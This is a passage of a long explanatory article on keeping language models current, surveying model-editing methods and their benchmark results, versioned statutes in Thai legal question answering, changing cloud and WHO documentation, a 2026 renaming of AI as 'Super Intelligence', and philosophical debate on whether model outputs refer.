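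### Many facts at once, and edits beside the weights

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, comes from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) and writes many facts together, spreading the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows how closely the two are related: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only penalizes the distance from it. If the columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $V$ the new values, the change to one layer is

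$$\Delta = (V - WK)K^\top(\lambda C + KK^\top)^{-1},$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. A large $\lambda$ leaves the old answers safer and the new ones less certain. A later variant, AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions that the old keys hardly use.

GRACE and WISE leave the original weights as they are. GRACE keeps a codebook, a list of keys with a replacement value for each. If the vector at a chosen layer is close enough to a key, GRACE substitutes that key's value. WISE trains a copy of one MLP on the edits and uses the model's activations to determine whether a question goes through the original or the copy.

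Researchers judge all these methods by three properties, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) defines formally. Let $f(q)$ be the original model's answer to a question $q$, $f^*(q)$ the edited model's answer and $o^*$ the new answer.

| Property | Requirement | Example after the edit about Burnham |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $f^*(q) = o^*$ for the edited question | "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" |
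| Generality | $f^*(q) = o^*$ for rewordings of it | "Who leads the British government?" |
| Locality | $f^*(q) = f(q)$ for unrelated questions | "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" |

Locality tests compare the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, whether or not those were correct. If the model named the wrong Japanese prime minister before an unrelated edit, it must still name the same wrong person afterward to pass.

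### A new office holder and a new name

ROME is well suited to replacing Starmer with Burnham, because the question's key stays the same and only the value changes. Related questions may need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that a model has to learn "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". By the same logic, an edit about the United Kingdom wouldn't teach a model what office Andy Burnham holds. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar limit when they used ROME to change the current year, because the model's verb tenses didn't change to match.

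The equations also suggest that the edit could distort answers about the past, although this is an inference, not an experimental result. In "Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom in March 2023?", the date comes after "Kingdom", so the key at that word can't reflect it. The edit therefore pushes the answer toward Burnham for 2023 too, and later layers would have to correct it. Putting the date first may not help much, because ROME uses random opening passages to make the edit hold whatever text comes before the subject.

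A change of name is harder to handle. Andersen Consulting became Accenture in 2001. A model whose training text ended in 2000 would have learned where Andersen Consulting has its offices, who runs it and when it was founded, with these facts stored under keys computed at the last token of "Andersen Consulting". A question about Accenture would produce a different key, because the model has never seen that word. A single edit could teach the model to complete "Andersen Consulting is now called" with "Accenture", but this changes only one answer under the old name. If the edit also affects the output for the new key, it pushes the model toward the word "Accenture" rather than the name of the chief executive.

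By this reasoning, which again comes from the equations and not from a test, the developer would need a separate edit for each fact that users might ask about under the new name. In principle, one edit could be enough if it made the new name's vector resemble the old one's in an early layer, so that everything the model had learned about the firm carried over. But ROME and MEMIT set their values to produce one particular answer. It is much simpler to add a sentence to the prompt that gives both names.

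The nearest existing test, part of the RippleEdits benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), checks whether an edit made under one name also works under another. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), a researcher changes the model's answer about the musician Prince's sibling and then asks about the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. Both names long predate the model's training, so this test is easier than one using a name that appears after the cutoff.

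Large reorganizations would require a great many edits. Even one for each ward that Vietnam's reform replaced would mean about 10,000.

### Editing under realistic conditions

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported early on that a model gradually loses earlier edits and unrelated facts as ROME or MEMIT applies one edit after another. With ROME, a single further edit could then disable the model.

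Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found problems even with single edits. They took questions from three ordinary benchmarks, kept those a model got wrong, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers. Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model. On average, Llama-2-7B then answered 38.5 percent of these questions correctly, whereas the usual way of testing edits gives about 96 percent.

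Much of that gap comes from two features of the older tests. They supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicted each later one, so a wrong first word couldn't lead to later errors. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B write until it stopped on its own, ROME's reliability fell from 95 to 48 percent and WISE's from 70 to 5 percent.

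Some of these failures may have more to do with the model's failure to stop generating text than with the stored fact. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then repeated the name. Other outputs continued with false claims, such as that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

The researchers then made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B as percentages. FT-M is a form of ordinary fine-tuning, and MEND trains a separate small network to produce the weight changes.

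| Method | Reliability, single edits | Reliability after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100 |

The paper reports an average reliability of 9.3 percent across three models for all methods except FT-M combined. However, its own results give that average only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, it is about 3 percent. FT-M averaged 40.5 percent but preserved few of the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of those answers but taught the models almost nothing.

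MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, though no method reached 30 percent on Llama-3-8B with any batch size. A developer who learns of changes week by week can't put them all in one batch. All these edits corrected a model's mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether it is harder to replace an answer that used to be right.

### Half a million updates from Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions based on differences between successive copies of the public database Wikidata from February to July 2024. Some of these updates reflect changes in the world, but others are old facts that a volunteer had only just entered or corrected. For example, one question asks who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian poet and mathematician.

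ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama-2-7B within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy on the updates had fallen to that of the unedited model.

Retrieval did far better. The system correctly answered nearly all of the updated questions, 79 percent of reworded questions, and 66 percent of questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. But the comparison heavily favors retrieval, because the system's store contained the benchmark's own questions with their answers. For an updated question, the system only had to find the same question in the store. A search engine would have to find the answer in a web page, which is much harder.

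The advantage almost disappeared when a question combined two updates. For example, to answer "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?", a system needs one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording easily misses the second entry. The system found both entries for only about 10 percent of such questions.

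Thede and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original matrices fixed and training small additional ones beside them. It beat the editing methods and, unlike retrieval, didn't slow down answers. Plain LoRA worked well for about 100,000 updates, after which the model began to forget. Blending each newly trained set of matrices with the previous one largely prevented this, and past that point the blended version did better than plain LoRA.

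LoRA was tested on an easier schedule than the editing methods, since it was trained on tens of thousands of updates together, in ten passes. Many developers could use that schedule too. If they can wait a few weeks to collect changes, they have little reason to apply them one by one.

### When an edit erases the past

A model that has learned about Burnham should still know when Starmer and Sunak were in office. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested this in *RAG or Learning?* with 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, about subjects such as corporate leadership and sports transfers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023.

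| Method | Questions about events before 2024 | Questions about one date in 2024–2025 | Questions that need several dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 |

ROME and MEMIT made the model worse on both old and new facts. With LoRA, the model learned most of the individual new facts but got somewhat worse on the old ones. LoRA hardly helped the model list everyone who had held a title during a given year.

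Simple retrieval also did badly on questions about the past, because the prompt limited the model to the retrieved facts and the store held nothing from before 2024. This problem is easy to fix. Chronos, the researchers' own system, sorts the retrieved facts by date and prompts the model to add relevant events from memory. Without that last step, its accuracy on the older questions with GPT-4o fell from 64 to 6 percent.

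In the benchmark's data for the first half of 2024, for example, the title of world's richest person passes from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk. After WISE applied the edits, the model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates. Liu and colleagues conclude that later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

The example also fits a simpler explanation, that the edits never took effect. WISE's overall score on questions about a single date was no higher than the unedited model's, and a model with a December 2023 cutoff would probably answer "Elon Musk" without any edits.

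ROME necessarily loses earlier answers when the date comes after the subject. "The world's richest person on January 28, 2024" and the same phrase with a March date produce the same key at "person", and a matrix can store only one value under one key, so each new edit replaces the last. Continued training doesn't have this particular limit, because it can adjust how every layer combines the subject with the date.

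### Longer sequences of edits

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that the collapse comes from fixable faults. One is that editing makes the new answer far too probable. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its original training an average probability of 49 percent, but a batched version of ROME raised edited facts to 99 percent.

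The edited matrices also grow with every edit. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, they were more than ten times their original size. The vectors from the five edited layers then made up 85 percent of the combined size of all the layers' vectors, overwhelming what the other layers contributed.

Their method, ENCORE, stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one. It also penalizes growth, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

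$$\Delta = (V - WK)K^\top(\lambda_p C + KK^\top + \lambda_n I)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda_p$ plays the same role as MEMIT's $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda_n$ keeps the change smaller. After 10,000 edits with this method in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B did about as well as before on six general tests. The method scored 89 percent for reliability and 78 percent for generality, compared with 50 and 49 percent for MEMIT.

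In these tests, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and a model can pass without ever writing the new answer. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 edits, one at a time, to Llama-3-8B with facts from CounterFact, one of the datasets that Gupta and colleagues used. They scored several methods by this lenient measure, which is the usual one for CounterFact, and again by whether the tokens of the new answer were the model's first choice.

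| Method | Reliability, lenient (%) | Reliability, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |

ENCORE wasn't in this comparison, so its strict score could be better or worse than these. HiEdit trains one small network to choose which layers to edit and another to produce the changes. It did much better on ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, where its reliability by the strict measure was 82 percent after 8,000 edits. After 20,000 edits, Llama-3-8B still performed about as well on general tests as it had before editing.

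Other methods have since handled far more edits. *KLOD* (2026) reports about 90 percent reliability on ZsRE after 150,000 edits, though locality fell from over 85 percent at 3,000 edits to about 60 percent at 150,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested its method on 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit and 2 million from another benchmark.

At least on small models, the number of edits is therefore now less of an obstacle than what the edits have to represent. ZsRE and CounterFact don't test whether a model can track a fact through successive changes or recall who held an office before. CounterFact's new answers are deliberately false, so that a model is unlikely to give them before the edit. A method could pass both tests with 150,000 edits and still fail on questions about Britain's succession of prime ministers.

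LightEdit, a system by Jung and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged. It saves each new fact as a sentence, adds the relevant sentences to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. It averaged 93 to 98 percent across reliability, generality and locality on three benchmarks. This is a form of retrieval, and it suits facts that keep changing, because a saved sentence can include a date and a developer can add a newer fact without deleting the old one. LightEdit would then have to consider the date when lowering probabilities, since the old answer is the right one for a question about an earlier date such as March 2023.

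## Laws and technical documents that change under the same name

Once a prime minister leaves office, their name is the right answer only to questions about the past. But an old version of a law can stay in use for years, because courts often apply it to events from before the amendment. The amended section keeps its title and number, so a citation alone doesn't show which version the writer meant.

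### One section and two texts

Section 77 quater of Thailand's Social Security Act determines who receives a dead person's old-age lump sum. Under the 1999 text, the money goes to the children, the spouse and the parents. A 2015 rewrite added siblings and grandparents, for cases where none of those relatives exists. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a woman's sister had no right to the money, although the woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses this case as an example. A model given the 1999 text reached the same answer as the court, but when given the 2015 text it placed the sister first among those entitled to the money.

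The first row of this table is the real case, with an invented year of death. The other two rows are imaginary.

| Death | Ruling | Text in force at the death | Text in force at the ruling | Does the sister get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2014 | 1999 | 1999 | No |
| 2012 | 2018 | 1999 | 2015 | Normally no |
| 2017 | 2018 | 2015 | 2015 | Yes |

The middle row is the hard case. A right like this usually arises when the person dies, so the law in force that day governs it even if the court rules years later. But the amending act may contain a transitional rule that extends the new list of relatives to pending claims, in which case the sister gets the money. In many countries, criminal law also makes an exception for defendants, who benefit from a milder law passed after the offense.

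Let $V(s, t)$ be the text of section $s$ in force on date $t$. A legal question has to be answered from $V(s, t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the date whose law governs the case. Finding $t^*$ is itself a legal question. Someone who asks in December 2026, "Can I claim my sister's lump sum?" is asking about the present, but $t^*$ may be in 2012. A system that always fetches the newest text will then give the wrong answer.

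### How much law changes after a ruling

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of Thai courts with the law as it stood on September 1, 2026. Just over half of the decisions cite at least one section that has since changed or disappeared. The share is 67 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23 percent for a specialized appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

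These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a decision is included if even one law it cites has changed, and any change of wording qualifies. In the benchmark the researchers built from such decisions, 71 percent of the cases cite changed law, but about 65 percent of the individual citations are still current.

They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The reference answers in 44 of them cite statutes, at least in part, but only nine record which version an answer relies on. By their count, none grades a model on the version. That count may be too low, since their list includes a 2026 Chinese benchmark on "applicable-law determination", which sounds like much the same task.

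*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) says that VLegal-Bench, which tests reasoning about Vietnamese law, covers multi-step inference, numerical thresholds and chains of exceptions. An amendment can change the thresholds and exceptions, so a model may reason well from a threshold that no longer applies.

### What the wrong version costs

The Thai benchmark, NitiBench+, has 1,670 cases. For each section the court relied on, it stores the text in force on the day of the ruling and the current text, if there is one. In the main experiment, 13 open-weight models received the facts, the questions and one of the two versions of these sections. Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 with the rubric that Thai bar examiners use, and the median grade was the final score.

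The table shows how many more points models scored with the text in force than with the current text. In the last two columns, the models had to search for the law themselves.

| Model | Amended law, text supplied | Repealed law, text supplied | Amended law, search | Repealed law, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
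| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 0.09 | 0.48 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

On cases whose law had not changed, the average difference was 0.02 points or less.

A repealed section has no current text, so the models had nothing to read in its place. The larger losses on repealed law therefore don't show that the models were misled. An assistant that searches today's law would more likely find the act that replaced the old one, and could then apply it by mistake. This may be why the choice of version affected Muse Glimmer more when it searched than when it received the text.

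The drop of a quarter of a point for amended law is small, but it averages two very different groups. In 331 of the 759 amended cases, only the wording had changed, and using the current text did not lower the score. In the other 428, the amendment had changed the rule that determined the answer, and the score fell by 0.45 points. The paper attributes this sorting to the researchers in one place and to a judge model in another, so it is unclear how much of it people did.

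In two of the cases, the amount of changed text does little to predict whether the answer changes. Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it equally between the spouses, but the answer to a question about two plots of land stays the same. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect buyers acting in good faith from "the two preceding sections", and the 1999 version protects them only from Section 115. Buyers therefore lost their protection against Section 114, the section at issue in the case, which reversed the answer.

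Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the size of each amendment by comparing three-character sequences. If $A$ is the set of sequences in the old text and $B$ the set in the new one, the distance between the texts is the share of all these sequences that occur in only one of them:

$$d = \frac{|A \setminus B| + |B \setminus A|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no sequence in common. Changes in wording alone hardly lowered the score at any distance. Changes to the rule lowered it by 0.21 points when the distance was below the median and by 0.54 when it was above, so a program that warned users only about large amendments would miss some that matter.

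Checking citations doesn't help much either. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how much the sections a model cited overlapped with those the court relied on. Where the rule had changed, reading the current text lowered this score by only 0.04. A check for invented or irrelevant citations would pass nearly all of these answers, because the cited section exists and is the right one.

The wrong text changed the models' reasoning more often than their verdicts. In the amended cases, the models agreed with the court on 57.6 percent of questions when given the current text and 59.2 percent when given the text in force at the time. For repealed law, the figures were 53.9 and 58.4 percent. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning in answers that still reached the court's verdict.

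### Searching the law as it stood on a given day

Britain, Australia and Canada publish point-in-time databases of statutes, which let a reader see an act as it stood on a chosen date. Each database stores every version of a section with its start and end dates. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a similar collection for Thailand, with 394,943 texts of 106,041 sections.

In the search test, the software showed only the versions of the law in force on the day of the ruling. Searches then found the sections the court had relied on 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when they used today's law. Models that often searched improved the most, and several that rarely or never searched did not improve.

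The software chose the date, so the test doesn't require the model to establish it, which may be the hardest step. A real user might write that her sister died "a few years ago", and the assistant would have to ask when, then look for a transitional rule before choosing a version of the law.

The date of the ruling can also be the wrong one to filter by, as in the middle row of the table about the sister's claim. The benchmark's repealed group includes cases in which the court applied a law that had already been repealed when it ruled, and a filter set to the ruling date would hide that law. The date of the events would be a better starting point for most questions about rights and offenses, though courts usually apply current rules to their own procedure.

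Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models, including commercial ones, on 500 of the cases. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, with 7.78 points when it could search and 7.40 from memory alone. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with search and 3.79 from memory. All these runs used the law in force on the day of the ruling, so they don't show how much today's text would lower the strongest models' scores. Among the 13 models in the main experiment, the scores of better models generally fell more when they were given the wrong text. But a model that remembers as much Thai law as Claude Fable 5.1 might detect that the version doesn't fit the case.

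Narcotics law was one of the three lowest-scoring fields. The paper attributes this to repeal, as 69 of the 74 narcotics cases rest on law that has since been repealed. But repeal can't be the whole explanation, because public law was among the three highest-scoring fields even though 45 of its 98 cases also rest on repealed law.

Storing dated versions of a court decision would not show that it has been overruled, because overruling a decision doesn't change its text. Lawyers use citators, services that list what later courts have said about each case, and an assistant would need the same information.

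### Cloud services and disease outbreaks

Technical documents also keep their names while their contents change. A cloud company may raise a storage limit or extend a service to new regions several times a year without renaming the product. Nakshatri and colleagues built the benchmark evolveQA from dated notices about such changes. They took 550 questions from updates to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 203 from updates to Microsoft's Azure, and 169 from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how many days of past data customers can get through an interface of Amazon Connect, a call-center service (the answer is 90).

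Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the changing details and wrote the questions and answers. The researchers tested 12 models. For each one, they discarded every notice published after the model's training cutoff and took the reference answer from the remaining notices. They also dropped questions whose answers hadn't changed before that date. Older models therefore lost no points for changes published after their cutoffs. People checked a sample of 100 items and found that just over 91 percent of the reference answers were correct.

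The models answered each question both freely and as multiple choice. The wrong options included earlier answers if there were enough of them. A control set covered unchanged details in the same three fields. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the 12 models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Source | Changed facts, free answer | Changed facts, multiple choice | Unchanged facts, free answer | Unchanged facts, multiple choice |
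|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 21 | 63 | 37 | 74 |
| Azure | 22 | 69 | 35 | 70 |
| WHO | 35 | 70 | 59 | 81 |

Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the newer fact but fail to produce it. When a model had given an outdated free-form answer, it chose the correct multiple-choice option 32 percent of the time on the WHO questions, 41 percent on Azure and 45 percent on AWS.

Those figures probably overstate how often the models had learned the newer fact. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Multiple choice also raised accuracy on unchanged facts by more than 20 points in every field, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. The gain on changed facts was larger than that on unchanged facts by about 5 points for AWS, 12 for Azure and 13 for the WHO. These differences are a rougher but fairer estimate of how much older answers interfere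 with recall, though they assume that the changed and unchanged questions are otherwise equally hard.

Between 23 and 54 percent of the free answers matched an earlier reference answer and so counted as outdated. Some of these may still have been true. "How many AWS regions support Kendra?" has one current answer, but "How does Kendra access user information?" has several, and a new method doesn't make the earlier ones false. (Kendra is an Amazon search service.)

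In the AWS tests, adding the current date to the prompt generally didn't help, but naming the product, topic and detail raised accuracy by up to 11 points. Dates in the question helped much more in the Vietnamese tests, possibly in part because Vietnam's reform changed the whole map on a single day, while AWS publishes small updates continually. A model can learn several successive values of an AWS limit without learning which is the latest.

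Programming libraries also change under the same name, but outdated code often produces an error. In 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, removed a function called `append`. If a model follows older examples and uses `append`, the code now stops with an error message, and an agent that runs the code can read the message and fix the code. Someone who relies on a repealed section of a law gets no such message. As with laws, the newest version isn't always the right one, because a project that still uses pandas 1.5 needs code that works with that version. The project's list of dependencies often gives the version number, so an agent can find it more easily than it can work out which date governs a legal claim.

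### When the name changes and the definition doesn't

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026), says the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording unless a later law or action changes them.

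This renaming is harder for a model than an ordinary one because the new name already had another meaning. Technology companies use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people in virtually every field, but the order's definition of Super Intelligence also covers a program that predicts which borrowers will default. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the State Department's web page for Pax Silica, a program to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". A model whose training data end before September could easily take this for a plan to build machines smarter than people.

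Searches now need both "AI" and "super intelligence", and you can't tell from a document's date which term it uses. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that a department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. The White House fact sheet for the order, however, applies the new term retroactively. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change, the fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the term became official, but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan".

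Government websites changed their wording at different speeds. Inside the Suits recorded that AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence" on October 2, and that it no longer used "AI" by October 29. In December, Giella still found both terms on other agencies' pages.

California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for advanced language models at or near superintelligence, which excludes the simple prediction program that the term covers in a federal press release. A table of names and dates would therefore also need a column for who is using the name.

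The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, possibly with changes to the definition of AI. If Congress adopts a different one, "Super Intelligence" could cover different systems in a document from October 2026 and in a later statute, and a reader would need the date to know which meaning applies.

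## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

Calling an answer outdated assumes it is about something. If a model with a December 2025 cutoff still answers "The British prime minister is Keir Starmer," that answer is false only if its words refer to Britain, the office and Starmer. Every test described so far relies on this assumption. Some philosophers deny that a model's words refer to anything, and those who accept that they do disagree about what connects the words to things.

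### The argument from strings

The skeptical argument has two premises:

1. A language model receives only strings of symbols.
2. Strings alone don't determine what they are about.

The skeptic concludes that a model's words don't refer to anything.

A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple and can't tell one from an orange. Many current models also train on images, but pictures are little help with much of what models write about, such as a repealed section of a law. As for the second premise, no one can tell from the string "AT&T" alone which of two companies it refers to.

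Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the worry that a language model's words don't refer to anything with ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A passerby can read the trail, but the ants haven't written anything about Peano. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine a brilliant octopus that learns English by listening in on people on land. It might use "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there.

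Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that whatever connects a word to its referent must be available to whoever uses the word. Many philosophers reject that assumption even for people.

### Kripke's chain and Putnam's Twin Earth

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whoever fits the information its user associates with it. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people often know too little about a name's bearer to single them out. Someone may have heard only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, but when they say "Feynman" they are still talking about Feynman.

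Kripke explains reference by a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who then use the name with other people. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because it leads back to him, even if the speaker has forgotten where the name came from. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend "to use it with the same reference" as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Much of the debate about language models is over whether they can meet it.

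Hilary Putnam made a similar case in 1975 for words that name kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet have been using it for the liquid found there. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they rely on experts to say which trees are elms.

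These arguments support externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what its user knows.

### Luke and "Peano"

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models through the case of Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the claim to a friend. His message is about Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. If the name referred to whoever fit Luke's information, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because reading one sentence, even a mistaken one, was enough for him to join a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

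Suppose a developer trains a model on the same sentence. The skeptic may be right about strings that nobody used to refer to anything, but the people who wrote the training text were referring to things. The strings in that text therefore have histories that connect them to those things, whether or not the model has access to the histories.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring, and that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words do refer. A model's ability to converse normally is some evidence that it belongs to such a community. Membership may also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models learn connections between words best.

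Kripke's condition is harder to meet, though Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the intention it requires can't be very demanding, since small children refer to people without having any thoughts about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind. They also limit their claim to the model's words and treat whether the model itself refers to Peano, as Luke does, as a separate question.

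### Water, H2O and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), replies that a word's history can't fully explain what the word refers to. To explain why one thing is the case rather than another, you have to cite a difference between them. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ played no part in it. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because all water contains oxygen, so oxygen has been present whenever H2O has.

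Chemists don't use "water" only for pure H2O, though an externalist who appeals to experts could argue that they do. They ask for a glass of water like everyone else, and their standards vary even at work. Ordinary water will do for a warm bath that keeps a reaction at the right temperature, while an experiment sensitive to isotopes may need something purer. Other speakers would have to defer to just the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that they could do this without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen consider unnecessary.

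This is a good objection to the idea that contact with a thing is enough to give a word its referent. It is less of a problem for models in particular, because "water" has the same history for human speakers. Whatever singled out H2O as the referent did so before Luke was born. He doesn't have to fix the referent again when he learns the word, and it isn't obvious why a model should have to.

Ostertag appeals to Kripke more directly. Each new speaker has to intend to keep the word's reference, so a causal connection without that intention isn't a chain in Kripke's sense. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts either is true.

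### Does training pass reference on?

In *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, Koch (2025) argues that reference doesn't require intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states at all. He points out that people use familiar names more or less automatically, so once they have learned a name, they need only avoid forming an intention to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something must ensure that they will go on using it as others do. An intention does this in people, and Koch thinks a model's design does it in a model, because developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them.

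On this reading, Kripke's condition is meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a model with no intentions can't decide to use a name in a new way. A user can tell a chatbot about an aardvark called Napoleon, and Koch allows that a chatbot could take over a name's reference from a user's message, though only within that conversation.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models build vectors from statistics, which doesn't appear to be how people learn words. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, or use words to apologize, and it is doubtful a model can do either.

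Green has a simpler argument that a model's words refer. He thinks words keep their usual meanings when a speaker utters them in a way that responds to their grammar, even if the speaker doesn't understand them. He calls this a "phatic act", a term he borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters wouldn't refer to anything. Language models are good at grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. His account also covers words such as "every" and "not", which don't name anything.

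In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch answers that he was describing what models are built to do, not how they do it, and that people who can't see or apologize can still refer. He then raises two objections to Green's alternative. The first is that a phatic act requires an intention to speak a language, since a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go". The second is that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, he hasn't referred to that person.

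The objection about the cough is in tension with Koch's own view, because if a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference, it could presumably also replace the intention to speak English. The made-up name is a more serious problem for Green, who needs something to connect the name "Starmer" to Starmer himself. The obvious candidate is Koch's account, on which the model got the name from people who were using it to refer to him.

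### Reference from the designers

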